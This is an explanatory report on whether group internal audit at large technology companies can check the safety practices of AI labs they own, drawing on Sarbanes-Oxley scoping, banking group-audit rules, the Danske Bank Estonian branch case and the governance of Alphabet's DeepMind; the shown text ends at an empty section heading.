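# Group internal audit and AI labs owned by large technology companies

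## Internal audit, financial controls and safety assurance

Internal audit is a company's own function for checking, independently of the managers it audits, whether risk management and controls work. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board of directors, usually through the audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee financial reporting, the outside auditor and internal audit. A large company generally has one internal audit function at the parent, usually called group internal audit. It covers both subsidiaries, which are separate legal companies controlled by the parent, and divisions, which are parts of the parent that are not separate legal entities.

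Some of the labs that develop the most capable AI systems are part of large technology groups. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Microsoft has its own AI organisation. Such a lab brings its group an unusual risk, because its models might help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, or might behave in ways their developers never intended. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to tests, safeguards and decisions. The parent company's directors are responsible for the whole group, so they have an interest in hearing from someone other than the lab's managers whether the lab follows its policy.

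Directors would want assurance, which to auditors means an independent conclusion, based on evidence, about whether something is as management says it is. Safety assurance covers whether a lab's controls against harm from its AI systems exist and work. Internal audit is the obvious function to provide it, since it already has access to the whole group and can report directly to the board. But in American listed companies, internal audit also has a large, continuing job unrelated to AI, helping to show that the accounts are reliable. How much capacity that job leaves for safety depends on what the law requires, how auditors choose what to examine, and what boards ask for.

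### The three lines, and who does what

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards, divides risk management into three lines. Its *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) describes the first line as the people who provide products and services and manage the associated risks. The second line provides expertise, monitoring and challenge. The third line, internal audit, provides independent assurance and advice on "all matters related to the achievement of objectives". In a lab, the first line would be the researchers who train a model and the teams that ship it, and the second would be a safety or risk office that sets limits and reviews releases. Internal auditors would check the work of both.

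That remit is not limited to finance, so under the profession's own definition internal audit can cover a lab's release process as well as its payroll. The three lines model has no legal force, though, and companies adapt it in different ways. The IIA circulated a draft update for comment in early 2026. *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model* (Morrison, 2026) describes a letter in which the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of governance professionals, urged the IIA to keep the model conceptual and avoid wording that companies might read as prescriptive. A company can therefore truthfully claim to follow the three lines without telling outsiders much about who checks what.

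Internal auditors are a company's employees or contractors, and they report privately on whatever the board has agreed they should examine. The external auditor is a separate accounting firm that publishes an opinion on the company's accounts for investors.

A lab's safety team designs tests, sets limits and advises on releases. Even if its members do this well and report the results candidly, they cannot give the board assurance about their own controls, for the same reason that a finance department cannot audit its own books.

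Model evaluation measures how a model behaves under test conditions. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and score its performance. A safety audit examines how the organisation handled the evaluation. It checks whether the test took place, whether it used the version that customers received, and whether the result reached the person who decided on release before the decision. A lab could run very good evaluations but get the results a week after launch. It could also keep flawless records of a test that measures nothing of interest, which is more worrying for an auditor who lacks the technical skill to notice.

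Internal audit works in a cycle. The chief audit executive keeps an audit universe, a list of the units, processes and risks that internal audit could examine, and ranks its entries by risk. The annual plan is based on this ranking and needs the audit committee's approval. For each audit, the auditors settle what standard they will judge against, gather evidence, write up their findings and agree with managers on remedies and dates. They later check whether the managers did what they promised. A lab that is missing from the audit universe will not appear in any plan, and if it is listed only as a cost centre, auditors will examine only its costs.

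Chief audit executives have two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board or audit committee, which approves the function's charter and plan and decides the chief audit executive's evaluation and pay. The administrative line runs to an executive who handles expenses, staffing and other daily matters. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 chief audit executives, 84% of them in the United States. At listed companies outside the financial sector, 95% reported functionally to an audit committee or board, and 78% reported administratively to the chief financial officer. The functional line protects independence, but audit functions overseen day to day by the executive responsible for the accounts probably still give the accounts plenty of attention.

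### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's quarterly and annual reports and take responsibility for the controls behind them. According to Mondaq's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Function Transition Period*, section 404(a) requires management to maintain adequate controls over financial reporting and assess their effectiveness each year, and section 404(b) requires the external auditor to attest to that assessment. In current practice, the auditor tests the controls and publishes its own opinion on them alongside its opinion on the accounts.

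Sarbanes-Oxley controls are meant to prevent or detect material errors in a company's published accounts. Many are simple. For example, one employee sets up a new supplier and a different one approves payments to it, or someone reconciles the bank balance with the ledger every month and a supervisor signs the result. If a weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error would not be prevented or caught, management must disclose a "material weakness" and cannot call the controls effective. Because this can hurt share prices and careers, companies put serious effort into testing the controls.

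Smaller and newer companies may soon no longer need an external auditor to attest to their internal controls. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* describes a plan, published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in May 2026, that would generally limit this section 404(b) requirement to companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and at least 60 months of SEC reporting. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, though they account for only about 6.5% of the market by public float. The plan was still a proposal when the law firm Seyfarth published *Less Is More?* (2026). Alphabet and Microsoft would remain fully covered, but even a very large company would be exempt during its first five years on the market.

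### How testers decide where to look

No company tests every control. The standard method works from the top down, and each step narrows the field.

The testers begin with the consolidated accounts, the single set of figures that combines the parent and everything it controls. They then fix materiality, the size at which an error would matter to a reasonable investor. A common rule of thumb puts it at 5% of income before tax, so that a group earning $40 billion before tax would start from

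materiality = 0.05 × $40 billion = $2 billion.

SEC staff warned in a 1999 bulletin that companies and auditors may not rely on the 5% rule alone, because a smaller error can still matter if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed earnings forecast, raises executives' bonuses or conceals an illegal payment. The rule also works poorly for a company near break-even, where 5% of profit is too small to be a useful threshold, so auditors usually use another base, such as revenue. Because several small errors can add up to a large one, auditors test to a lower threshold than the overall one.

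Once materiality is set, the testers identify the significant accounts, the lines that could plausibly contain a material error, such as revenue, stock-based pay, or data centres and equipment. They trace each account to the units and processes that produce it, and mostly exclude units that could not contribute a material error, alone or together with other small units. From what remains, they choose the key controls, those they would rely on to prevent or catch such an error. They then check whether each control would work if people followed it, and whether people did follow it during the year.

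Now suppose that the $40 billion group owns an AI lab that sells nothing to outsiders and spends $1.5 billion a year on salaries and computing. The lab's entire budget is smaller than materiality, so there is little reason to test controls particular to the lab. Its payroll may be tested anyway, because it runs through a system that the whole group shares. If the lab's spending rises to $10 billion, the lab comes into scope, and testers examine who approves computing contracts, how the company values share awards, and which costs it charges against profit at once and which it spreads over several years. They still have no reason to examine the decision to release a model, because releasing a dangerous model without the required tests does not misstate any account.

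Both filters therefore exclude safety. The first selects units by their effect on the accounts, and the second selects controls by the same measure, so even a lab large enough to pass the first gets an audit of its costs. Neither takes into account how much harm a unit could do to other people. This is not a defect in the method, which exists to protect readers of accounts. It only becomes a problem when a board takes a clean result on Sarbanes-Oxley controls as a sign that the lab is under control more generally.

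Safety at a lab is material to its parent in the sense that investors would care about it, because a catastrophe would cost the parent dearly in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. But the accounting rules deal with such losses only once they are probable, or at least reasonably possible, and the matching control is a procedure by which the legal department tells finance about claims. That procedure can work perfectly while the lab's safeguards fail. Harm that never leads to a claim against the company does not reach the accounts, and some of the harms that safety frameworks address could be of this kind, such as help to a weapon-maker whom nobody traces back to the model.

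Section 302 reaches a little further, because the SEC's rules under it cover "disclosure controls", the procedures by which a company gathers what it must put in its reports, including text as well as figures. If an annual report describes the group's AI risks, the executives who certify it need some process for learning about those risks. The securities laws therefore give internal audit a legitimate but narrow reason to examine the lab. An auditor relying on it would check whether the description is complete, not whether the safeguards work.

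### Is internal audit built around Sarbanes-Oxley?

Corporate internal audit is older than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the Act hardly concerns it. People who doubt that group audit can say much about AI safety often assume that internal audit is built around the Act, which is wrong as a claim about law and history. The IIA dates from 1941, six decades before the Act, and in a March 2026 policy paper it conceded that the statute "does not explicitly recognize the role of internal audit", according to Accounting Today's *IIA recommends SOX update*. The paper aimed to change that, and the IIA (2026) announced its recommendations as a way to strengthen investor protection and make compliance more efficient. In a comment to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, the IIA also called for fuller integration of internal audit into the compliance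 framework. If Congress agreed, internal audit would presumably become more closely tied to financial controls.

The claim is more plausible as a description of how auditors spend their time. Management needs evidence for its yearly assessment of controls, and internal auditors know how to test controls. The external auditor may also use some of their work, which reduces its effort and the company's fees. The Internal Audit Foundation asked chief audit executives how they expected to divide their audit plans over the next 12 months. The table gives the average shares for the relevant areas. The last column covers about 100 companies, many of which also appear in the first.

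| Audit area | Sarbanes-Oxley in place (167 respondents) | Not in place (204 respondents) | Listed companies outside finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reporting, including Sarbanes-Oxley testing | 30% | 4% | 34% |
| Operations | 11% | 22% | 12% |
| Compliance other than Sarbanes-Oxley | 11% | 18% | 9% |
| Cybersecurity | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Other IT | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| Other financial areas | 6% | 8% | 6% |
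| Risk management programmes | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Governance and culture | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Risks not listed elsewhere | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Financial reporting is by far the largest block of internal audit work wherever the Act applies. It seems to displace mainly operations and general compliance work, which is where one would expect an audit of a lab's release process to fall. But about two thirds of the audit plan at a listed company goes to work other than financial reporting, so the plan is not built around it, and a board that wanted safety audits could reassign hours to them.

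A group's internal audit function might have few people to spare for its AI lab. Listed companies outside finance with more than 50,000 employees had on average about 82 internal auditors, counting contractors, compared with 320 at financial firms of that size. If these companies spend 34% of their audit time on financial reporting, as the average listed company does, the equivalent of roughly 54 people remains to cover cybersecurity, fraud, suppliers, regulation and operations across a very large group. Across all sectors, 30% of chief audit executives described their funding as insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier.

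The survey also found that 80% of chief audit executives at listed companies outside finance are responsible for the Sarbanes-Oxley programme. In that role they are closer to the second line than to the third. Companies large and small seem to treat this arrangement as routine, though perhaps they should not. The Foundation acknowledges that such extra duties may raise questions about independence and workload.

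These figures are averages of chief audit executives' own estimates of what they planned, and they do not identify any company. The questionnaire has no category for AI or product safety. An audit of a lab's safeguards could fall under operations, compliance, IT or the 1–2% for unlisted risks, so the survey does not show whether such audits take place.

*The Evolution of SOX* (2023), by the consulting firm Protiviti, covers compliance costs, hours and numbers of controls. Accounting Today's *Organizations spending more time on SOX compliance* reports that 58% of more than 560 audit and finance leaders had put more hours into compliance than the year before. This suggests that compliance work is still growing two decades after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The figure does not show what share of internal audit's time goes to compliance, and by 2026 it is three years old.

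Stock exchanges could have filled the gap with their own rules, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) does require every listed company to have an internal audit function. That function must give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal control. Companies may outsource it to a provider other than their external auditor. New listings currently have one year to comply, and *IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026) describes an August 2026 proposal to extend this to five years. The exchange argues that other requirements will protect investors in the meantime, listing an independent audit committee, a report on the external auditor's quality controls, and the certifications and assessments under Sarbanes-Oxley. These all concern the accounts or the people who check them, and none would tell a director whether a product is safe.

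Nasdaq has no such rule, although Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period* notes that many larger Nasdaq companies have an internal audit function anyway. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all trade on Nasdaq. Neither the exchange nor Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to have an internal audit function, let alone to audit AI safety. Each company's board and audit committee decide what the function covers, and no rule prevents them from including the AI lab.

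### What a safety audit of a lab would ask

If an audit committee put the lab on the audit plan, the auditors would judge it against its own framework and release procedures, and any applicable law. Their main questions would be fairly ordinary.

1. Did the lab run the tests that its framework requires? The auditors would need a list of all the models the lab trained or released in the period, preferably drawn from computing and deployment records and not from the safety team's own files. They would match it against dated test results. The likely gap is a model that never got onto the safety team's list, perhaps because only employees used it or because it counted as a minor update.
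2. Did the tests cover the version that went out? A model can change between its last evaluation and its launch.
3. Who approved the release, with what authority, and on what information? Here the evidence is a dated approval, together with the papers that the approver had at the time. An approval that postdates the launch is a finding, and so is a summary that leaves out a bad result in the underlying logs.
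4. Were the required safeguards in place on the day, and did they work? A framework may demand filters on dangerous requests, or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), once the model crosses a capability threshold. Auditors can check the settings as of the release date and try some of the safeguards themselves.
5. Did anybody grant an exception, and did the board hear of it?
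6. Did managers close the findings from earlier tests, incidents and audits? Auditors should look at the repair itself, since a ticket with the status "resolved" proves only that someone changed the status.

An experienced auditor with no background in machine learning could answer a good part of this, because matching lists, comparing dates and checking who signed take the same skills as testing payments. Judging whether the tests were any good is harder. If the lab's evaluation for biological weapons is too easy for its results to trigger a threshold, or so badly run that the model never shows what it can do, every item on the list can still pass and the board will receive a reassuring report about a worthless control. To judge the quality of the tests, internal audit needs its own specialists or outside experts who are independent of the lab. An audit report that does not cover the quality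 of the tests should make that omission clear to the directors.

### What outsiders can see

Investors, regulators and researchers see only part of this work. Annual reports contain management's conclusion on financial controls and, for large companies, the external auditor's opinion on them. Proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting, describe the board's committees and their duties. Audit committee charters are generally on company websites. Some developers publish frontier safety frameworks and reports on the testing of individual models. Of these disclosures, only the external auditor's opinion gives an independent conclusion about controls, and it covers only controls over financial reporting.

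The evidence that would settle the matter stays inside the company: the audit universe, the annual plan, the reports, the list of overdue findings, and what the chief audit executive tells the audit committee in private. Companies have understandable reasons for this. Managers speak less freely to auditors whose reports will become public, and a report on weak safeguards would help an attacker.

The public documents therefore support weaker conclusions than they may appear to. A charter may let internal audit examine any part of the group, but this does not show that auditors have ever examined the lab. A proxy statement may give a committee responsibility for AI risk without describing the evidence that directors receive. Companies do not have to announce safety audits, so the lack of a published one does not prove that none took place. The fullest accounts of what group auditors did, and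 of how boards used their reports, come from other industries, where investigators and courts examined company records after a scandal or a fatal accident.

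## How group audit covers subsidiaries: banking rules and the Danske Bank case

Banking supervisors have written the most explicit rules on how internal audit should cover a group of companies. They did so because a banking group may own banks in a dozen countries, each with its own licence, supervisor and board, and trouble in a small one can damage all the others. This happened to Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, through its business in Estonia. A law firm's report on the case shows what group auditors examined, how they rated it and what the directors were told, which outsiders rarely see.

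### Two arrangements for a bank inside a group

The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body in which supervisors agree on common standards for banks. The Basel Committee (2012) issued guidance on internal audit in June 2012, drawing on lessons from the financial crisis. Its principle on groups now forms part of the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026). The board of each bank in a group should make sure that one of two arrangements is in place:

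1. The bank has its own internal audit function, which is accountable to the bank's board and also reports to the group's head of internal audit.
2. The group's internal audit function does the work, and does enough of it at the bank for the bank's board to meet its legal and fiduciary duties.

Either way, the parent's head of internal audit sets the strategy, audit method and quality checks for the whole group, and the group's audit function decides the audit scope. The subsidiaries' boards have a right to be consulted on how the function is organised, and local law takes precedence.

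Resident auditors know the staff, the language and the systems, but working every day beside the people they audit can make them less independent. Visiting auditors are freer to raise problems, though in a short visit they may see only what their hosts show them. To protect the independence of resident auditors, the Committee relies on the second reporting line to the parent. It also tells group auditors to draw on local knowledge. Neither measure helps much unless someone at head office checks what the local people report.

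Each country decides how to apply the Committee's guidelines, which are not law. Bahrain's central bank copied the principle almost word for word into its own rulebook, as *Internal Audit within a Group or Holding Company Structure* (2018). It made the parent's duties compulsory by changing the Committee's "should" to "must", but kept "should" for the choice between the two arrangements.

In its 2018 position paper *Internal audit within a group*, the European Confederation of Institutes of Internal Auditing (ECIIA), which represents 35 national institutes, set out what it considers best practice for banking groups. The paper starts from the principle that group internal audit is accountable for overseeing audit work throughout the group. Subsidiaries' audit committees are expected to endorse the group's audit charter and policies, and the group's audit committee or chief audit executive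 considers any deviation. Group internal audit recommends to the local board whom to hire or dismiss as head of local audit, and steers that person's appraisal and pay.

This gives head office a lot of power over people who formally answer to someone else. The committee behind the paper consisted of chief audit executives from eight European banks, including Santander, UniCredit and Nordea, who could be expected to favour a strong centre. Their case is still a good one, because a local head of audit whose salary depends on the local chief executive has little reason to report bad news to head office. The ECIIA accepts that other options are possible, and that local regulation and company law come first.

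### From the list of companies to the boardroom

A group audit begins with the audit universe, the list of everything that could be audited. The chief audit executive starts with the companies that the group controls and adds branches, divisions, shared functions such as IT, and work done by contractors. The Basel Committee expects every activity and every entity of a bank to fall within scope. A list of legal entities is not enough, because one activity can run through several of them. For example, one company may employ the researchers, another may own the data centre and a third may sign the customers, so an audit of any one of them would cover only part of the work. A list of activities alone can hide a small unit that does the same thing differently from the rest of the group.

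Banks should update the risk ranking of these entries at least once a year, with input from senior managers and the board, and should consider future as well as current risks. If the ranking relies heavily on size, small subsidiaries end up at the bottom and may wait years for an audit.

The ECIIA expects each subsidiary to have its own audit plan that uses the group's methods and forms part of the group plan. The subsidiary's directors cannot postpone an audit without the group audit committee's prior approval. For example, if group auditors want to examine how the subsidiary checks its customers, the directors cannot decide on their own to wait a year. The rule does not stop them from asking for additional audits.

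A bank's audit charter should also let its auditors speak to any member of staff, examine any entity and see any record, including the minutes of decision-making bodies. Even with this authority, an auditor needs an account on the local system and the ability to understand what is in it, and bank secrecy or privacy law may restrict what information can leave the country.

If auditors throughout the group use the same tests, rating scale and follow-up rules, a "satisfactory" rating means roughly the same thing in each country, and the group's directors can compare results across countries. Group internal audit should also review the quality of local audit work from time to time, because local auditors may not apply the shared methods properly.

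If senior managers leave a finding unresolved, the chief audit executive tells the board or its audit committee. Under the Basel guidance, the chief audit executive should also tell the board if risk managers and executives disagree sharply about how much risk the bank is running and the risk managers have not reported the disagreement. This duty matters for any organisation with a safety office.

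Even if every auditor comes from the parent, the subsidiary's directors remain responsible for satisfying themselves that the bank's controls are adequate and that internal audit is effective there. Directors who accept the second Basel arrangement therefore have to ask what the group's auditors examined at their bank.

### When the unit has no board

A division has no directors of its own, so no independent director there can approve a local audit plan, demand an extra audit or receive findings. The head of the division is a manager and therefore among the people being audited. All independent oversight has to come from the parent's board, which divides its time between the division and everything else the group does.

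Group audit can get access to a division more easily than to a subsidiary, because the division's records belong to the parent and there is no second board to negotiate with. The lack of a second board may also matter less than it seems. A subsidiary's directors can all be executives of the parent, and such a board adds formal approvals but little independence. Legal form matters most if the subsidiary has outside directors or a regulator that holds its board to account.

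Outside banking, including at technology companies, the parent's board and its audit charter mainly determine how internal audit covers a subsidiary or division. The Basel Committee tells bank auditors to follow sound professional standards, such as the IIA's, and adds its own principle on groups. The IIA's 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards apply in every industry, but none of their 15 principles is specifically about groups of companies.

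### Danske Bank in Estonia

The main source for the case is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) by the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle. Danske's board commissioned the report, for which the firm reviewed more than 12,000 documents and interviewed 49 people. The firm also advises the bank on other matters, so it does not present its investigation as impartial or fully independent. It concluded that the board, the chairman and the chief executive had not breached their legal duties. That conclusion deserves more caution than the report's chronology, which contains many documents that embarrass the bank. Estonia's financial supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, said in *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018) that the findings confirmed the results of its own proceedings at the branch.

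Danske completed its purchase of Finland's Sampo Bank in February 2007 for a little over €4 billion. The deal included a small Estonian subsidiary that had served customers from Russia and other former Soviet states since the 1990s. A separate group of employees looked after these customers, whom the law firm calls the Non-Resident Portfolio. There were between 3,000 and 4,000 of them at any time, never more than about 4% of the Estonian unit's customers.

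Within months, in June 2007, Russia's central bank warned the Danish supervisor that customers of the Estonian bank were taking part in doubtful transactions worth "billions of rubles monthly". In August the Estonian supervisor issued a critical inspection report in Estonian. Danske's legal and compliance departments told the Danish supervisor that the inspectors had made no material observations. Group internal audit told the Danish supervisor, when asked, that local internal auditors had looked more closely and found nothing of note. An English summary of the inspection report, which clearly criticized how the bank examined its non-resident customers, reached Copenhagen about three weeks after Danske's written reply to the Danish supervisor.

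In 2008 Danske turned the subsidiary into a branch, an office abroad that belongs to the same legal company as head office. Danske had planned to move its Baltic banks onto the group's IT platform, but dropped the plan in August 2008 as too expensive and too demanding. The branch kept its own systems, so the group's customer systems and its monitoring of transactions and risks did not extend to Estonia. Many of the branch's documents, including customer files, were in Estonian or Russian.

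Between 2007 and 2015 the portfolio had about 10,000 customers in total, who made and received about 7.5 million payments. About €200 billion flowed through their accounts, which is the total flow, not an estimate of laundered money. By September 2018 investigators had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those that matched the most warning signs, and judged the vast majority suspicious. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too but could not put a figure on it. A bank rarely has enough information to prove that money came from a crime.

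Danske Bank's Estonian branch was small by some of the measures a group might use to rank its units, but its profit was large for its size. The branch held about 0.5% of the group's assets, and the bank set aside little capital against its non-resident customers because they borrowed very little. Yet the branch earned 10.7% of the group's profit before tax in 2011, and in 2013 the non-resident customers brought in 99% of the branch's profit before credit losses. Late that year, managers in the business unit above the branch saw the problem, noting that "over-normal profit is usually a warning sign".

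### Five audits before the alarm

Group internal audit examined the branch even though it was small and distant. Bruun & Hjejle list five of its reports between 2008 and 2013 on the branch's customer checks or its controls against money laundering.

| Date of report | Subject | Rating | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | Anti-money-laundering procedures | Satisfactory | Second of five |
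| August 2011 | Compliance and anti-money-laundering | Satisfactory for compliance, fair for anti-money-laundering | Second and third of five |
| November 2011 | Dealings with customers, including identity checks | Satisfactory | Second of five |
| November 2012 | Anti-money-laundering | Extensive | Best of four |
| August 2013 | Checks on non-resident customers | Reasonable | Second of four |
| March 2014 | Non-resident customers | Action needed | Worst of three |
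| June 2015 | Anti-money-laundering | Action needed | Worst of three |

The branch's rating fell from "reasonable" to the worst available in seven months, although the bank had not changed its customers in that time. Most of the early reports mentioned shortcomings, such as missing documents, but the ratings stayed comfortable, and the 2012 report made no recommendations. The rating scale also changed twice, which would have made it harder for a director to follow the branch over the years.

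Local auditors led the 2013 audit. Unusually, colleagues from outside the branch also took part, but this was evidently not enough, and the audit still gave a favorable result. In April 2014 group internal audit told the audit committee that the local internal auditor had not followed procedures and was "under surveillance". A member of Danske's compliance staff later described the third line's work as "Green audit reports all the time until a new auditor from Group stopped by".

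The good audit ratings also did harm because other people relied on them. When the Danish supervisor asked about high-risk customers in 2012, the group's compliance department cited the audit reports to reassure it. In April 2013 the branch met the Estonian supervisor and emphasised the same reports. The branch drafted the minutes, which said the supervisor accepted that the branch's internal rules met the requirements, and the supervisor added a reservation about the branch's unusually high appetite for risk. Danske's legal department then sent these minutes to the Danish supervisor as evidence that all was well, which made local audit work look like a regulator's approval.

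The Estonian supervisor also informed the Danish authorities of its findings in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014, according to *Exceptional release of cross border payments made by banks in Estonia*, a publication of Estonia's central bank, Eesti Pank.

### The whistleblower and the visit of February 2014

On 27 December 2013 an employee of the branch emailed four people at the bank, including a member of the executive board, the top managers who run Danske under its board of directors. The employee wrote that a British-registered customer had filed false accounts in the United Kingdom, that someone at the branch had helped it replace them with other false accounts, and that the branch had kept doing business with it. The recipients asked group internal audit to investigate, using staff from outside the branch.

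The auditors confirmed some of the allegations in a letter of 13 January 2014. They also found that account managers were monitoring payments by hand for so many customers that doing it effectively was "in fact impossible". They worked at the branch from 3 to 6 February and emailed draft conclusions to Copenhagen on the third day. They could not identify where the money came from or who the beneficial owners were, the people who ultimately owned or controlled the customers. A branch employee had told three auditors that the files left out the owners because the information could cause trouble for clients if the Russian authorities requested it. The auditors recommended a full independent review of all non-resident customers.

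The three-day site visit found more than the five earlier reports had. The visitors had a tip that named a customer and described a method, so they knew what to look for. They also asked who owned the companies, whereas earlier auditors had mostly checked whether procedures existed. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the tip and how much from the new people. Danske Bank has since written that the investigations showed it had "reacted too late and too slowly".

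The managers reacted quickly at first. On 5 February the chief executive suggested considering an immediate stop to new business and a controlled wind-down of existing business. Two days later a working group planned to close the branch to new offshore customers, end all business with intermediaries (unregulated firms that moved money for unknown clients), obtain an outside opinion on procedures, review customer files, consider action against staff, and decide whether to inform the authorities.

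Most of these tasks were not fully carried out. Within a week the working group had allowed exceptions to the ban on new accounts. The branch stopped trading bonds for the intermediaries, but some of them continued to make payments. The outside consultants reported 17 control deficiencies, all "critical or significant". The working group discussed action against staff but took none. As far as Bruun & Hjejle could establish, it reported to no regulator, apart from a possible informal call to the Estonian supervisor.

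The auditors had asked for an independent review of customer files, but the branch had relationship managers write memos on their own corporate customers, and a committee that included the branch's managers decided which customers to keep. By early 2015 the branch had ended its relations with 853 customers, 23% of the segment, and in the first half of that year it seems to have planned to keep most of the others.

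In July 2014 group internal audit tested this work on a sample of eight customers that the branch had already cleared, and criticised the results. It was weaker on the allegations themselves. In June 2014 the compliance department had listed seven of them as unverified or only partly verified. In October the auditors nevertheless passed on to the audit committee the business unit's statement that the allegations "have all been investigated", and said they agreed with it.

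Less information reached the directors at each level. The audit committee received a detailed summary of the findings in April 2014. The full board received a shorter audit report and an oral briefing about the steps managers were taking. Neither body received the whistleblower's emails, the consultants' report or the Estonian supervisor's inspection report, whose draft one compliance employee called "close to the worst I have ever read". The executive board heard in October that there was "no cause for panic". Bruun & Hjejle found that each report of a problem came with an assurance that someone was dealing with it, and it cleared the directors partly for that reason.

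The branch ended the business only after outside pressure increased. In July 2015 a bank that cleared most of the branch's dollar payments declined to continue, and the Estonian supervisor ordered changes. At the end of 2015 the branch closed the division that held the portfolio. In March 2016 the Danish supervisor reprimanded Danske's board for not identifying the branch's money-laundering risk. Later that month group internal audit tested a sample of new customers and closed its remaining findings.

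### What would carry over to an AI lab

The most obvious parallel between Danske's branch and an AI lab is the use of separate systems. A lab may train and test models on systems that the rest of the group does not use and that the parent's routine monitoring does not cover. Danske knew in 2008 that keeping the branch off the group platform required extra compliance work, but it then relied on the branch to describe its own controls. A parent that leaves its lab on separate systems also risks depending on the lab's own account of its controls, unless the parent's auditors have their own standing access to the lab's records.

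The language barrier between Copenhagen and the Estonian branch has a partial parallel in AI labs. Estonian and Russian are easy to translate, and Copenhagen had an English summary of the first critical inspection by September 2007. The more serious problem was that the branch often supplied the summary, the explanation and the reassurance together. A lab's researchers write in English, but a group auditor who lacks the skill to judge their tests will probably turn to the lab for an explanation, as Copenhagen turned to the branch. Because people know when they cannot read a language, this dependence may be harder to notice than a language barrier.

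AI labs would also have the problem of reviews by interested parties. A model team that investigates its own missed safety test is much like relationship managers who judge their own customers. Group auditors at Danske saw the weakness in a sample of eight, but the branch stayed in charge of the review.

Other causes of Danske's failure apply less well to an AI lab. The branch was a minor part of a bank dealing with a financial crisis, and most of the strategy papers sent to the group hardly mentioned its non-resident customers. A parent that spends billions on an AI lab is unlikely to overlook it, though its directors may hear mostly about products and costs. Investigators at Danske also judged that 42 employees and agents had been involved in some suspicious activity, and the bank reported eight former employees to the police. Dishonesty on that scale is not an obvious risk in a lab. Skipped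 tests there seem more likely to result from haste or overconfidence, which auditors would need different methods to find.

Legal form explains less of the Danske case than one might expect. The branch had no board with legal duties of its own, only management committees and an advisory board for the Baltic businesses that included people from the group. But when the 2007 warnings arrived, it was still a subsidiary, and its resident auditors reported nothing significant. That set-up was roughly the first Basel arrangement. Turning a lab's division into a subsidiary would create directors who could ask questions, but would not by itself give them anyone able to answer.

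A lab would be harder to audit than the branch for two reasons. First, Danske's auditors had a legal standard to apply, because Estonian law required the bank to know its customers and watch their payments. Supervisors in two countries and the banks that cleared the branch's dollar payments were also watching it, and much of the pressure that finally closed the portfolio came from them. Second, banks have to keep payment records, so investigators could load 87 million old payments into a database and reconstruct a decade of business. If a lab never ran a test before a release, or ran it and kept no log, auditors who arrive years later can discover that the record is missing. They may be able to repeat the test if the lab kept the model, but they cannot recover what the people who approved the release knew that day.

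## Alphabet and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models for Google, the main business of the listed parent company Alphabet. The lab has its own chief executive and public identity, but it is not a separate legal entity. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research team based mostly in California. The London company still exists as a subsidiary, DeepMind Technologies Limited, which has its own directors and accounts and does part of the lab's work. Banks would call the lab a division with a subsidiary inside it.

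### The UK company and its two directors

DeepMind Technologies Limited is controlled by DeepMind Holdings Limited, also a British company, which holds at least 75% of the votes and can appoint and remove directors, according to Britain's official company register (Companies House, *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*). Google LLC is an intermediate parent above DeepMind Holdings, and Alphabet is the ultimate parent.

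DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, signed in July 2025, describes a subsidiary that sells research and development to the rest of the group. All of its £1,325 million revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which also employ its whole workforce. The directors wrote that the merger with Google Brain "had no impact on the operations of the company". The biggest change in the lab's management for years therefore barely affected the legal entity, and an audit of that entity alone would reveal little about how the lab works.

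The company had two directors in 2024, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Demis Hassabis, who became the lab's chief executive at the merger, was not one of them. The directors listed three principal risks: competition in a changing market, new laws, and the group's ability to attract talented people. None of the three is about harm that a model might cause. The directors also stated that the company's policies "effectively identify, evaluate, manage and mitigate" its risks, but they described no evidence for this.

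Ernst & Young, which also audits Alphabet, gave the accounts a clean opinion. For the directors' narrative, its job was only to check that the text was consistent with the accounts and met the legal requirements, and it stated that it otherwise expressed no assurance conclusion on this material. Because the claim about effective risk management appears a few pages before the auditor's signature, a reader could easily assume that the signature covers it.

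Neither the strategic report nor the directors' report mentions internal audit. This is weak evidence about what auditors do, because British law does not require a private company to describe its internal audit. The law requires a statement of governance arrangements from companies with more than 2,000 employees, or with both revenue above £200 million and a balance sheet above £2 billion. Google UK, a sister company, publishes one. DeepMind Technologies employs nobody directly and had total assets of £687 million, so it appears to meet neither test. If Alphabet moved the staff's contracts to DeepMind Technologies, the law might require more disclosure about governance even if the research did not change.

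The accounts give more detail on how the two directors learn what is happening at the company. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement that Alphabet also posts on its own website, managers give the Alphabet board information on business relationships, research collaborations and compliance, and "that information is shared with the Company's directors". DeepMind's board therefore learns about compliance at its own company from what managers have told Alphabet. The Basel Committee's rules on auditing subsidiaries do not apply to DeepMind, and nothing in the two directors' published reports suggests that Alphabet has adopted similar ones.

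### Is the lab large enough to matter to the accounts?

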